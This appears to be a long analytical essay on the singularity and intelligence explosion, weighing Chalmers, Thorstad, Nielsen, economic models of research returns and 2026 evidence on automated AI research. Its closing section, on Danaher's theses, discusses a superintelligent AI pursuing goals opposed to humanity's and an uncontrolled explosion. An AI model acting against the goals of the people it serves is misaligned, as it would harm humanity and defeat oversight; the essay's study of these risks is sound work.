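In the comments on Riley Harris's summary of the paper for the Effective Altruism Forum, one reply cites Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023), who show that growth can be hyperbolic even when research has strongly diminishing returns. Kremer's loop, with machine researchers in place of births, is an example. So the growing difficulty of finding ideas would prevent an explosion only if it outpaced growth in the number of researchers.

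A defender of the paper answers that Thorstad presents diminishing returns as one of several reasons to doubt the singularity, not as a decisive one. A good argument for the singularity would have to overcome these reasons. The defender adds that the paper concerns machine intelligence, while Erdil and Besiroglu write about the economy. The distinction is fair because an economy could boom on cheap machine labour without any machine surpassing the best human minds.

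Others attack the idea of bottlenecks. One argues that intelligent systems find ways around obstacles, as they must have done to become superhuman at chess and Go. But these games are poor evidence, because a chess program can play millions of practice games in an afternoon, whereas a new chip factory takes years to build. Another points out that researchers can often substitute one input for another. If they run short of data, they can look for algorithms that need less or use more computing power to generate it. Such substitution weakens Thorstad's claim that a single bottleneck is enough.

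Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three ways AI might speed up its own progress: through better software alone, through better software and chip designs, or through both of these and faster chip production. If better software alone is not enough to cause an explosion, adding improvements in chip design or production still might be. A bottleneck in chip production would slow the third kind of explosion without ruling out the first.

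One commenter also demands a testable claim from Thorstad, asking what evidence, short of the explosion itself, would convince him. One possible answer, based on the table of generations, is that AI systems design their own successors for ten generations without the gains shrinking. That would be strong evidence against an early ceiling, but it would not establish that the gains would last for another forty generations.

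### Feedback and exponentials

J. Storrs Hall, in Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2*, objects to the word "singularity" because positive feedback produces exponential growth, not infinite values. Even if the whole Earth turned into uranium-235, he writes, a simple exponential could describe the explosion. He adds that people have long been making themselves more intelligent, and that this feedback has produced exponential growth. For example, someone with pencil and paper can multiply ten-digit numbers, and someone with a search engine can do far more.

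Kremer's equation showed that this is not true of all feedback, and the objection doesn't affect Chalmers's argument anyway. The column of constant 10% gains grows exponentially, and it passes 10,000 but never becomes infinite.

Hall's forecast is more useful than his objection because it can be tested. He measures intelligence by its effect on the economy, and starts from Hanson's finding that growth sped up about 250-fold with farming and 60-fold with industry. He guesses that each jump is a quarter the size of the last, so the next would be about 15-fold. World output would then double every year instead of every fifteen, after a transition of about a decade in the 2020s, 2030s or 2040s. Two jumps are hardly evidence of a trend, but a world economy still growing at 5% in 2060 would refute the forecast.

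### Belief without enough evidence

Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher who works on AI, made a more radical objection. Computer scientists can prove that some problems can't be solved by any ordinary computer. Bringsjord argued that an ordinary computer also can't create a machine that solves them, so AI could never lead to AI++. Chalmers replied that AI++ need not solve such problems. Ordinary computers may be able to match the intelligence of both a mouse and Einstein, which differ enormously, and nothing suggests that Einstein is near the limit of what such computers could reach.

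Bringsjord and two co-authors also compared belief in the singularity to belief in miracles, since both concern momentous events that nobody can observe now. They argued that a rational believer must either deduce the event from premises that are certain or infer it from good evidence. They said believers in the singularity had done neither, and called them fideists, people who believe on faith. They concluded only that nobody yet has adequate grounds for expecting the singularity, not that it won't happen.

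This is a fair criticism of Good's "unquestionably", but it is too strict as a criticism of Chalmers. He claims only that the singularity deserves to be taken seriously, and no forecast about technology follows from premises that are certain. Vinge replied that pure deduction has little use outside mathematics. He recommended planning for several scenarios and watching for signs of each. He also didn't mind if a few of the people involved had faith, because entrepreneurs need some.

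In *Intelligence Explosion* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon made a narrower claim, which uncertain premises can support. They argued that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100 and a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow through an intelligence explosion. An uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, they wrote, while a controlled one would bring enormous benefits. They did not assume that Moore's law would continue or that progress in AI would accelerate. They gave a date instead of Chalmers's "within centuries" and wrote "chance" instead of his "will", although a "good chance" could mean 30% or 80%.

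### Multiplying the steps

Michael Nielsen (2011), in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, put numbers on the steps. Event A is that people build computers of at least human intelligence within 100 years. Event B is that those computers rapidly improve themselves until they are far more intelligent than people. Event C is that this transforms the world beyond recognition. C can't happen without B, or B without A, so

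p(C) = p(A) × p(B given A) × p(C given B)

Someone might give A a probability of 70%, B a probability of 40% if A happens, and C a probability of 60% if B happens. The probability of a singularity is then 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.168, or about 17%. This person thinks two of the three steps are more likely than not, but still doesn't expect a singularity. Nielsen proposed ranges for these probabilities rather than particular numbers. In his view, a person who chose a probability outside them would be claiming to know more about brains and computers than anyone did.

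| View | A | B given A | C given B | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest reasonable | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2% |
| Lowest moderate | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.2% |
| The example above | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 16.8% |
| Highest moderate | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 51.2% |
| Highest reasonable | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 72.9% |

This method doesn't need the qualifier "absent defeaters", because each probability already includes the chance of a war or a ban. Nielsen gives a major collapse of civilisation within the century a probability of at least a few per cent. His event C is vague, as he conceded when a reader asked what "unrecognizable" meant.

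Another reader objected that the answer depends on how many steps one counts. If one splits the last step in two and gives each half the range from 0.2 to 0.9, the lowest reasonable result falls from 0.2% to 0.04%, although nothing about the world has changed. Nielsen replied that the two halves must multiply to the same probability as the original step. He is right about the arithmetic, but his ranges come mostly from a general sense of ignorance, which gives no basis for deciding where one step ends and the next begins.

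Thorstad and Nielsen disagree most about B. Nielsen thinks that giving B a probability much below 10% would require deep insight into why machines can't keep improving themselves. Thorstad thinks sustained explosive growth is so unusual that its probability should stay low until someone produces strong evidence for it. Reducing the probability of B from 40% to 1% in the example cuts the result from 17% to 0.4%. The record of drugs, crops and chips favours Thorstad's starting point, but the products in those fields didn't do the research themselves.

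## Automated AI research: a thesis with measurable premises

AI systems now do some of the research that produces better AI systems, so people can begin to measure a feedback that Good could only imagine. The argument about where it leads goes roughly like this:

1. AI systems will come to do most AI research.
2. Better AI software will then amount to more, faster and abler researchers.
3. Their extra work will improve the software faster than further improvements become harder to find.
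4. So software progress will speed itself up, even if the number of people and computer chips stays the same.

"Software" includes training data and working methods as well as code and algorithms. Chan, Winter and colleagues, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, explain in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) why the argument concentrates on software. A laboratory can put a better AI system to work almost immediately, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. Unlike Chalmers's argument, this one doesn't require a machine more intelligent than every human or a scale for comparing their intelligence.

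### Altman's event horizon

Altman (2025) made a much less definite claim in *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He thought humanity was close to building digital superintelligence, and that the world was so far much less weird than one would expect.

An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole past which nothing can return. A traveller falling into a very large black hole would notice nothing unusual while crossing it. The metaphor implies that there is no way back, but it doesn't identify anything to observe. A lack of visible upheaval can't count against Altman either, because he has already said the takeoff feels less strange than it should. His claim that superintelligence is "close" is a real forecast, since superintelligence might never come, but "close" doesn't specify a date, so the claim wouldn't be refuted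 if superintelligence hadn't arrived by a particular year.

TechRadar quotes Altman's view that "the singularity happens bit by bit" as people climb a long arc of exponential progress. The percentage growth rate is constant in exponential growth but will rise if automated research speeds itself up, so Altman's description, taken literally, contradicts the thesis. TechRadar also counts three predictions about AI and robotics in the essay, and these could prove false. But human researchers could also build a useful robot, so its arrival would not be evidence that AI research had begun to speed itself up.

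In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thanked Altman for the essay but accused him of trying to convince readers that everything would be fine. Mowshowitz argued that by default it would not be. Neither man can settle this disagreement without some account of how fast the takeoff would go.

### When software speeds up its own progress

As Forethought points out, AI improving AI is only one example of a positive feedback loop, and such loops lead to accelerating growth only under certain conditions. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive the condition from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In its common form, the model is

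A'/A = cR^m A^(−b)

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | The level of software: how little computing it takes to train a system of a given ability | If A doubles, half the computing is enough |
| A'/A | The percentage rate at which A grows | |
| R | Research effort | |
| m | How strongly extra effort speeds up progress | At m = 0.5, four times the effort doubles the pace |
| b | How quickly improvements become harder to find | At b = 0.3, each doubling of A cuts the pace by 19% |
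| c | A constant | |

While people do the research, R grows only as fast as laboratories can hire them. If AI systems do it on a fixed stock of chips, software that needs half the computing can run about twice as many of them, so R grows in proportion to A. (This assumes that running a system gets cheaper along with training it.) Replacing R with A and absorbing the new constant into c gives

A'/A = cA^(m − b)

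The growth rate now rises with A only if m is greater than b, that is, if m/b is greater than 1. Many writers call this ratio r, the returns to research effort. In the general equation for the economic chain, p is 1 + m − b. Kremer's weaker equation has an m of 1.2 and a b of 0.6, so its ratio is 2.

In the table, m is 0.5 throughout and the first doubling of A takes a year. Only b differs.

| | b = 0.3 (m/b = 1.67) | b = 0.5 (m/b = 1) | b = 0.7 (m/b = 0.71) |
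|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 10.4 months | 12 months | 13.8 months |
| Fifth doubling | 6.9 months | 12 months | 20.9 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 12 months | 41.8 months |
| All ten together | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20.2 years |

With a ratio of 1.67, all the later doublings fit into about two more years, and the formula then gives an infinite value. With a ratio of 0.71, software keeps improving, but each doubling takes 15% longer than the last.

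Progress can still surge for a while when the ratio is below 1. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems do expert-level research for about what today's systems cost to run, one leading company's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. With m at 0.5, a thousandfold increase in effort multiplies the pace of progress about 32 times. Even with the ratio at 0.71, the first ten doublings would then take less than eight months instead of 20 years, and about 25 doublings would pass before progress slowed to its old pace. These figures assume that nothing except researchers limits progress, which is doubtful.

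The two September papers define "intelligence explosion" differently. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that become infinite in finite time, and focus mainly on a milder "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as people and chips. Chan and colleagues use it to mean that AI compresses years of progress into months or less. Progress that sped up this much but later slowed would be an explosion only by Chan and colleagues' definition.

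### Estimates of the ratio

Nobody can observe m or b directly, but history contains a clue about their ratio. If software improves at a steady percentage while research effort grows, the extra effort must be just making up for the growing difficulty. The ratio m/b then equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort, with both rates on a logarithmic scale. (Doubling effort every year and quadrupling software efficiency would give a ratio of 2.)

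Cunningham and colleagues assume that effort has roughly tripled every year, because staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year and the world's supply of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. Estimates of software progress vary much more:

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied m/b |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining, small systems | 0.37 |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining, the largest systems | 0.83 |
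| 3-fold | Pretraining | 1.00 |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of training | 1.14 |
| 10-fold | All stages of training | 2.10 |

The first three estimates cover only pretraining, the long first stage in which a system learns from a huge body of text, so they leave out any gains laboratories made in later stages. The threshold falls in the middle of the range, so it is hard to say even whether the loop would speed up or slow down.

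Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one score, allows a rough check on estimates of software progress. In Epoch's data, each tripling of training compute goes with a rise of about 7 points, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that tripling software efficiency has the same effect. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, which should add about 10 points. The index should therefore rise by about 17 points a year if software efficiency triples annually, and by about 25 if it grows tenfold. In Epoch's September 2026 figures, the recent trend is 14 points a year, and the rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra works out at about 16. These rates favour an estimate near threefold and a ratio near 1, though information about training compute since 2024 is scarce.

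Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) estimated m/b separately for three subfields of AI research, with central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues call the uncertainty substantial, but calculate that if the ratio stayed at these levels after full automation, and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half.

The year and a half depends on more than the ratio. In the first column of the doubling table, where the ratio is 1.67, the pace takes about four years to rise tenfold if software efficiency is tripling every year when the loop closes, and two years if efficiency is growing tenfold every year. A jump in the number of researchers at the start would shorten the time, and a shortage of computing would lengthen it.

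### Experiments need computers

Researchers have to test their ideas for better ways to train AI systems, and this takes computing power. In 2024 OpenAI used only about a tenth of its research computing for the final training of the products it released, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Most of the rest went to experiments. A million automated researchers with the same number of chips as before might therefore spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

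The effect of the queue can be estimated from research spending. If a laboratory divides its budget sensibly, a 1% increase in one input raises research effort by 1% multiplied by that input's share of spending. Salaries have made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. If human or automated labour has the same share in research, increasing the workforce a thousandfold without adding computing raises effort only tenfold. For software progress to speed itself up, m/b would then have to exceed 3 instead of 1, and none of the estimates is that high.

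Better software might also reduce the computing each experiment needs, which would shorten the queue and bring the threshold back down. Chan and colleagues regard this as the open question. The limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Small experiments may not show what works in huge systems, but researchers have already extrapolated successfully from very small ones. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to estimate how easily laboratories can replace computing with labour from their responses to price changes, but the results were inconclusive.

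Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that past software improvements mostly helped large systems, which is another reason for doubt. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the possible effect with an extreme formula in which a system's ability equals the amount of computing multiplied by either the software level or the amount of computing, whichever is smaller. With 100 units of computing, raising the software level from 50 to 100 doubles ability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. However, they also argue that laboratories have had little reason to look for methods that don't need more chips, because their supply has grown every year. If the supply stopped growing, laboratories might find some.

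AI may also speed up only the parts of the work that are easy to check. Researchers can quickly test whether a program runs faster, but they need longer to find out whether a new design for a whole system is better. And easy improvements can run out. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast, however many researchers work on it. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a time and then stalls at the part that AI can't improve.

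Time is another constraint. The largest training runs can last three months or more, so doublings in less than three months would need another method, such as repeatedly improving a system that has already finished its main training. Some research also has to happen in sequence. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a July 2026 report by Phil Trammell for Epoch AI. According to the report's title, limits on working in parallel could delay a singularity even after AI takes over research.

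### What the laboratories report

Nearly all the evidence about AI's part in AI research comes from companies that sell AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that people wrote code by hand before 2023, then began to copy short pieces from chatbots. Since 2025 they have used agents, AI systems that can write and edit whole files on their own. The share of the company's approved code written by AI rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.

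Anthropic also publishes an index of the share of its research and development that AI does with only high-level human supervision. According to Chan and colleagues, the figure rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings. The gap between 80% of the code and 26% of the research suggests that writing code was never most of the job.

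The index measures who does the work, not how fast knowledge advances. If the 26% took no time and everything else took as long as before, a project would finish about 1.35 times as fast. At 90%, it would finish ten times as fast. So the rise from 1% to 26% could be the start of a steep climb and still have had only a modest effect on progress.

Other figures from Anthropic show an effect in the same direction, but its size varies. The company's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Staff surveyed about its Claude Mythos Preview model estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, since a thousand lines may do what fifty could. People are also poor judges of their own speed. In a survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, technical workers reported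 gains of 1.4- to 2-fold.

Anthropic compared its models' judgement with that of human researchers on decisions about what to do next in a project. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time. The 2025 models had done so 50% of the time, which is no better than the researchers. If choosing among ideas is the part of research that is hardest for AI, as many sceptics suspect, this result weakens their case, though Anthropic was testing its own product.

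The clearest trend at OpenAI is in spending on coding agents. Willison (2026) describes a chart from a company report showing the median researcher's daily bill rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Most of the increase came after late July, when he guesses staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also said in July that the share of its research computing devoted to coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. This is good evidence that its researchers find the agents useful. But spending is an input, and if research effort has risen sharply while software improves no faster than before, m/b is lower than the historical estimates imply.

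OpenAI says its systems now routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of the paper by Chan and colleagues. In the paper, Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can complete in hours or days. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that a person had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Systems that need this help are valuable, but they do not yet replace researchers.

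### What outsiders can measure

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon. Its researchers set AI systems tasks, mostly in software, and record how long each task takes a skilled person. A system's horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, lists these approximate values:

| Year | System | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
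| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 6 hours |
| 2026 (by May) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours |

From 2022 to 2025 the horizon grew 8-fold, 10-fold and 9-fold a year. This progress is "extremely striking", as Clark says, but it is close to a steady exponential. METR's longer series does show growth speeding up. In January 2026, METR put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024, against about 196 days over the whole period since 2019. Even a faster trend would not prove that software was speeding up its own development, because laboratories were also buying far more chips, and the thesis is about what happens when other inputs stay the same.

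The measure is also unreliable above 16 hours with METR's current tasks, as METR warned in May 2026. METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least that long. Clark reports that Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, thought a horizon of about 100 hours by the end of 2026 was not unreasonable. Checking that forecast would require much longer tasks.

Another METR experiment comes closer to the thesis because it estimates the cost of improving AI itself. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. After 82 improvements, they could do it 33 times as fast. The Decoder reports that METR estimated the cost of human work in two ways, by interviewing two of the most active contributors and by having an AI model judge the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work, or some $2,500,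 for each further 1% of speed, a figure METR calls very uncertain. METR then gave six AI models a version that people had already optimised heavily, with little help from AI agents, and let each model spend up to $10,000.

The speedrun concerns one small model, and the agents started after people had made the easy improvements. Still, this kind of test could reveal the ratio. If each new generation of AI needed fewer resources than the last to achieve the next 1% improvement, even as the remaining improvements grew harder, ability would be growing faster than difficulty.

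*When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that the existing evidence is insufficient to measure automated AI research or forecast where it is going, because it depends on patchy information that companies release voluntarily. That was a reasonable conclusion, and the releases of 2026 have increased the amount of evidence more than they have improved its independence.

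### The verdicts of 2026

At present AI mostly helps human researchers, so research effort does not yet rise in proportion to software. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply m/b, which they take to be 1, by the increase in research effort from one more point on Epoch's index and by the number of points gained from better software. They put the number of points at 6.5 per logarithmic unit of software improvement. Progress becomes self-sustaining if the product exceeds 1, so each point must increase research effort by at least 15%.

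They then compare that threshold with experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to programmers was not clearly above zero. If Anthropic's engineers have since become four times as productive, each point has raised their productivity by about 9% on average (1.09^16 ≈ 4). The product is then 0.56, well short of 1. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, so the true product is probably lower.

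The result is fairly robust. The table repeats the calculation with the range from METR's survey and with the fastest estimate of software progress.

| Gain in productivity over the 16 points | Product if software improves 3-fold a year | Product if it improves 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2-fold | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4-fold | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only the combination of the two most optimistic figures passes the threshold, and Epoch's index gives some reason to doubt the tenfold estimate. A more serious weakness is that 9% is an average. If one of the two doublings in the fourfold gain had come with the last four points, each of those points would have brought 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the return is rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

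Chan and colleagues reach almost the same conclusion with a different emphasis, finding that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion but that newer systems are likely approaching it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so it is not independent confirmation. Extrapolating from recent trends, they tentatively suggest that AI could complete research projects of several months by mid-2028. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Clark, wrote in a personal capacity. They have an obvious interest in portraying their companies' products as powerful, although they also ask governments to supervise those companies more closely.

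Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September 2026, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Whether he is right depends on what the phrase means. METR (2026), a note that shares two authors with the economics paper, finds that people use it in at least three ways: for any feedback from AI's abilities to its improvement, for feedback strong enough to cause faster-than-exponential growth, and for improvement with no human involvement. Amodei's claim is true in the first sense, and has been since chatbots first helped to write code for better chatbots. Nobody has yet shown that it is true in the second sense. The process is still far from meeting the third definition, as Anthropic's own figure of 26% shows.

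The sceptics accept that AI helps. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd judges that it has made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to accelerate progress greatly. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, asks in the title of a September 2026 essay where the intelligence explosion is, and he interprets OpenAI's scores on real research tasks as flat. Flat scores on hard tasks count against the claim that the explosion has begun, but they are weaker evidence about the next few years, because a system can fail a task outright until it has nearly all the abilities the task needs.

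Forecasters have given probabilities for different events. In a METR study in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance and the median superforecaster an 8% chance that growth in effective computing (chips and software together) would triple in speed by 2029. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without people by the end of 2028. These forecasts are compatible, because a laboratory could automate all its research and still progress at an ordinary pace if experiments were the bottleneck or improvements had become much harder to find.

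### Which observations would decide it

The two camps disagree partly about how soon to be alarmed, but they would look at much the same data. Todd thinks an upward curve in benchmark results would be the clearest signal of an acceleration. Chan and colleagues would watch the share of research contributions that come from AI and the speed at which software becomes more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues want to estimate their product repeatedly to see whether it approaches 1, and for this they need laboratories to publish how they divide spending between people, experiments and running AI agents.

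*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a criterion that does not require an index of intelligence. A system shows "recursive gain" if it contributes to a successor that needs less work to make the next improvement of similar size, or that makes a larger one with the same resources. Recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue from one system to the next, so one generation of gain is not enough. A company that improved its models faster only by spending more would not meet the criterion either.

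To convince a sceptic, the pace of progress would have to keep rising after AI had taken over nearly all the research, even after accounting for growth in the supply of chips. An early surge would not be enough, because a sudden thousandfold increase in the workforce produces one even with m/b at 0.71. A defender should give up the software-only version if laboratories handed over nearly all their research to AI and each further improvement then took longer than the last. Slow progress before that handover would be much weaker evidence against the thesis, because its first premise would not yet have come true.

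The dispute about computing could be settled sooner. Laboratories could randomly vary how much labour and experimental computing each team gets, then compare the teams' progress. This would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour in the experiment, or asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or twice both. If doubling the researchers helped almost as much as doubling both, limited computing would be a minor problem. But if it barely helped, even a million more researchers would not start an intelligence explosion without more chips.

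## What a singularity thesis has to contain

Anyone who doubts the argument about automated AI research can say which premise they doubt and what result would change their mind. Few other claims about the singularity are that clear, and several writers have proposed general standards for such claims.

The computer scientist Amnon Eden began to study the subject in 2009. He found that critics had valid arguments, but that nobody could tell exactly what they were arguing against. For a conference on computing and philosophy in Munich, Eden (2010) drew up five questions:

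1. What is the singularity hypothesis, and what exactly does it claim?
2. Could evidence refute or support it, and if so, how?
3. Is the singularity a sudden break or a drawn-out process?
4. What evidence suggests that one will happen by 2050?
5. What is accelerating, and which measurements show it?

In *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), Eden, Steinhart and colleagues extended the list to fifteen. They wanted scientists and philosophers to turn the idea into a "coherent and falsifiable conjecture".

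The American writer Henry Adams could have answered most of the five questions a century earlier. As Eden and colleagues recount, he proposed in 1904 to measure technological progress by the coal that society consumes. In 1909 he published a formula for the length of each phase of history, which led him to expect a singularity by about 2025. He had a quantity, a pattern and a date, but coal was a poor measure of progress. Britain now burns a small fraction of the coal it burned in 1904, which by his measure would mean that its technology has declined.

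Eden's five questions also don't cover whether the conclusion follows from the premises. For example, someone could prove that coal consumption was accelerating towards a particular date, but that would be a reason to expect a coal shortage then, not a singularity.

### Three ingredients

Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, holds that every careful account on which a singularity occurs by the middle of this century has three ingredients. The first is acceleration in some quantity, such as economic output or the computing power that a dollar buys. The second is discontinuity, a turning point in human history that may take hours or decades. The third is superintelligence, which Eden describes as minds so far beyond ours that IQ scores would be meaningless for them.

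The 2012 chapter required only acceleration and discontinuity. Eden explains that he and his co-authors thought these already implied superintelligence, but they don't. The chapter cites Alvin and Heidi Toffler, who wrote in 1970 that output in advanced societies doubled every fifteen years and that the doubling time was shrinking. The Tofflers expected the change to an economy based on knowledge to matter more than the Industrial Revolution. Their account includes acceleration and discontinuity but not superintelligence, so it meets the 2012 definition but not the 2016 one, which requires all three. The same is true of Nordhaus's economic singularity.

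Both tests exclude Sandberg's linear takeover, in which machines become superintelligent by gaining the same amount every year. This is odd, since superintelligence that arrived at a steady pace could change human life just as much.

A more basic limitation is that the 2012 test shows only whether a text is *about* a singularity hypothesis. It helped the editors define the subject of their book. The sentence "One day an accelerating technology will suddenly produce a superintelligence" has all three of Eden's ingredients, but it gives no reasons for the prediction, and no observation could refute it.

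Eden also asks writers to specify whether they expect superintelligent machines or superintelligent humans. This is a good demand because evidence for one is not evidence for the other. For example, a chatbot that writes better code does not show that a brain implant will improve anyone's memory. Eden then describes the machine version as mostly dystopian and the human version as mostly utopian. This is too simple, because he warns in the same report that any superintelligence, including a posthuman one, might care as little about ordinary people as road builders do about an anthill.

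### Acceleration without a break

The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson (2012), in *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*, has a theory that Eden's scheme shuts out. Chaisson measures the complexity of a system by its energy rate density, the power that flows through each kilogram of it. He uses other units, but in watts per kilogram some of his figures are:

| System | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|
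| The Sun | 0.0002 |
| Human body | 2 |
| Human brain | 15 |
| Laptop | 28 |
| Human society, world average | 50 |
| Car | 100 |

He finds that the growth of this quantity has accelerated. For human societies, it was about 3 among hunter-gatherers 300,000 years ago, 10 among farmers 10,000 years ago and 50 in the industrial societies that began to appear two centuries ago. It is about 200 in the richest countries today.

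Chaisson concludes that a technological singularity "is indeed near", but he uses "singularity" for any major milestone in the evolution of complexity, including the formation of stars and the origin of life. He thinks the coming one is no more significant than those were. He also says his data can't show whether machines will replace people, merge with them or live alongside them.

Eden calls this a powerful counterargument to the singularity. He reads Chaisson as accepting acceleration and superintelligence but rejecting discontinuity. Yet the two may hardly disagree, because whether something counts as a discontinuity depends on whose history one has in mind. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs was a turning point for them but made no difference to the Milky Way. A thesis therefore also needs to specify whose history it is about.

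It's also doubtful that Chaisson accepts superintelligence. He writes that his figures measure complexity, not intelligence, and that a modern computer's high score doesn't make it more intelligent than a person. Even as a measure of complexity, energy rate density gives implausible results for some household objects. A 3-kilowatt kettle that weighs 3 kg when full scores 1,000 watts per kilogram, more than sixty times as much as a brain. Chaisson expects some outliers, but anyone who used his measure to date a singularity would have to justify excluding objects like kettles.

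### Core claims and strong claims

In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky objected to definitions offered without arguments and gave each of his three singularity schools a core claim and a strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so people can predict when new technologies will arrive |
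| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict a future that contains minds smarter than their own |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds will be better at making minds smarter still | Each improvement leads to more than one further improvement on average, and progress surges until it produces superintelligence |

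Yudkowsky thinks the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. If advances in technology speed up further advances, people will learn how to improve intelligence sooner. Since intelligence is the source of technology, smarter minds would then speed technology up further and build stranger things. But any of the core claims could be true without the others. In Leontief's economy, for instance, output grows exponentially without anyone getting smarter.

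His example of a conflict is a forecaster who extends Moore's law to 2099. Suppose the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years and machines smarter than people arrive at the start of 2040. Extending the law gives another 29.5 doublings by 2099, an increase of about 760 million times. But suppose those machines design chips a thousand times as fast as people do, and nothing else slows them down. Two years of design work then takes them about 17.5 hours, so they finish all 29.5 doublings in about three weeks and reach the transistor count forecast for 2099 in January 2040.

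Someone who expects smooth exponential progress could answer that engineers have used computers to design chips for decades without breaking the trend. The trend could survive smarter designers too, if each doubling became harder exactly as fast as the designers improved. That could happen, but then the strong claim of the intelligence explosion would be false. So Yudkowsky is right that the two claims conflict, though only once smarter machines arrive. A forecaster can consistently use exponential trends to predict when those machines will arrive and stop relying on the trends after that.

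The strong claims are riskier than the core claims, and more useful for that reason. If each improvement leads to 0.9 further improvements on average, progress stops after an average of ten improvements, counting the first. At 0.99 the average is a hundred, and above 1 there is no limit. The core claim, that smarter minds are better at making minds smarter, is compatible with all of these numbers. A writer who predicts an explosion therefore also has to show that the number is above 1, which is the hardest step.

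### Danaher's three theses

In *The Singularity*, a post on his philosophy blog, John Danaher (2012) aims to explain why the singularity might threaten humanity. He separates three theses and treats each as one position on a scale.

| Thesis | What it claims | Other positions on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Each AI will create a more intelligent one, up to some limit of intelligence or resources | AI surpasses people without an explosion; AI only matches people; human-level AI never arrives |
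| Unfriendliness | An AI more intelligent than people is highly likely to have goals opposed to ours or to act against our goals | Such an AI is highly likely to be friendly |
| Inevitability | People can't avoid creating an unfriendly AI of this kind, and it will be able to achieve its goals | People create one but keep it powerless; they create a friendly one instead; they create neither |

Danaher's forecast of catastrophe needs all three theses, although he allows that AI could be dangerous enough without an intelligence explosion. Someone who accepts the first two but thinks people can learn to build friendly AI has reason to be cautiously optimistic. Evidence for an explosion is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the outcome will be very bad or very good.

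One argument for unfriendliness is that the range of possible minds is vast and most would have goals that conflict with ours. Danaher replies that this assumes every possible mind is equally likely. He thinks Stuart Armstrong and Nick Bostrom have a more promising argument, that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal. But this shows only that an unfriendly machine is possible, and the thesis requires it to be highly likely.

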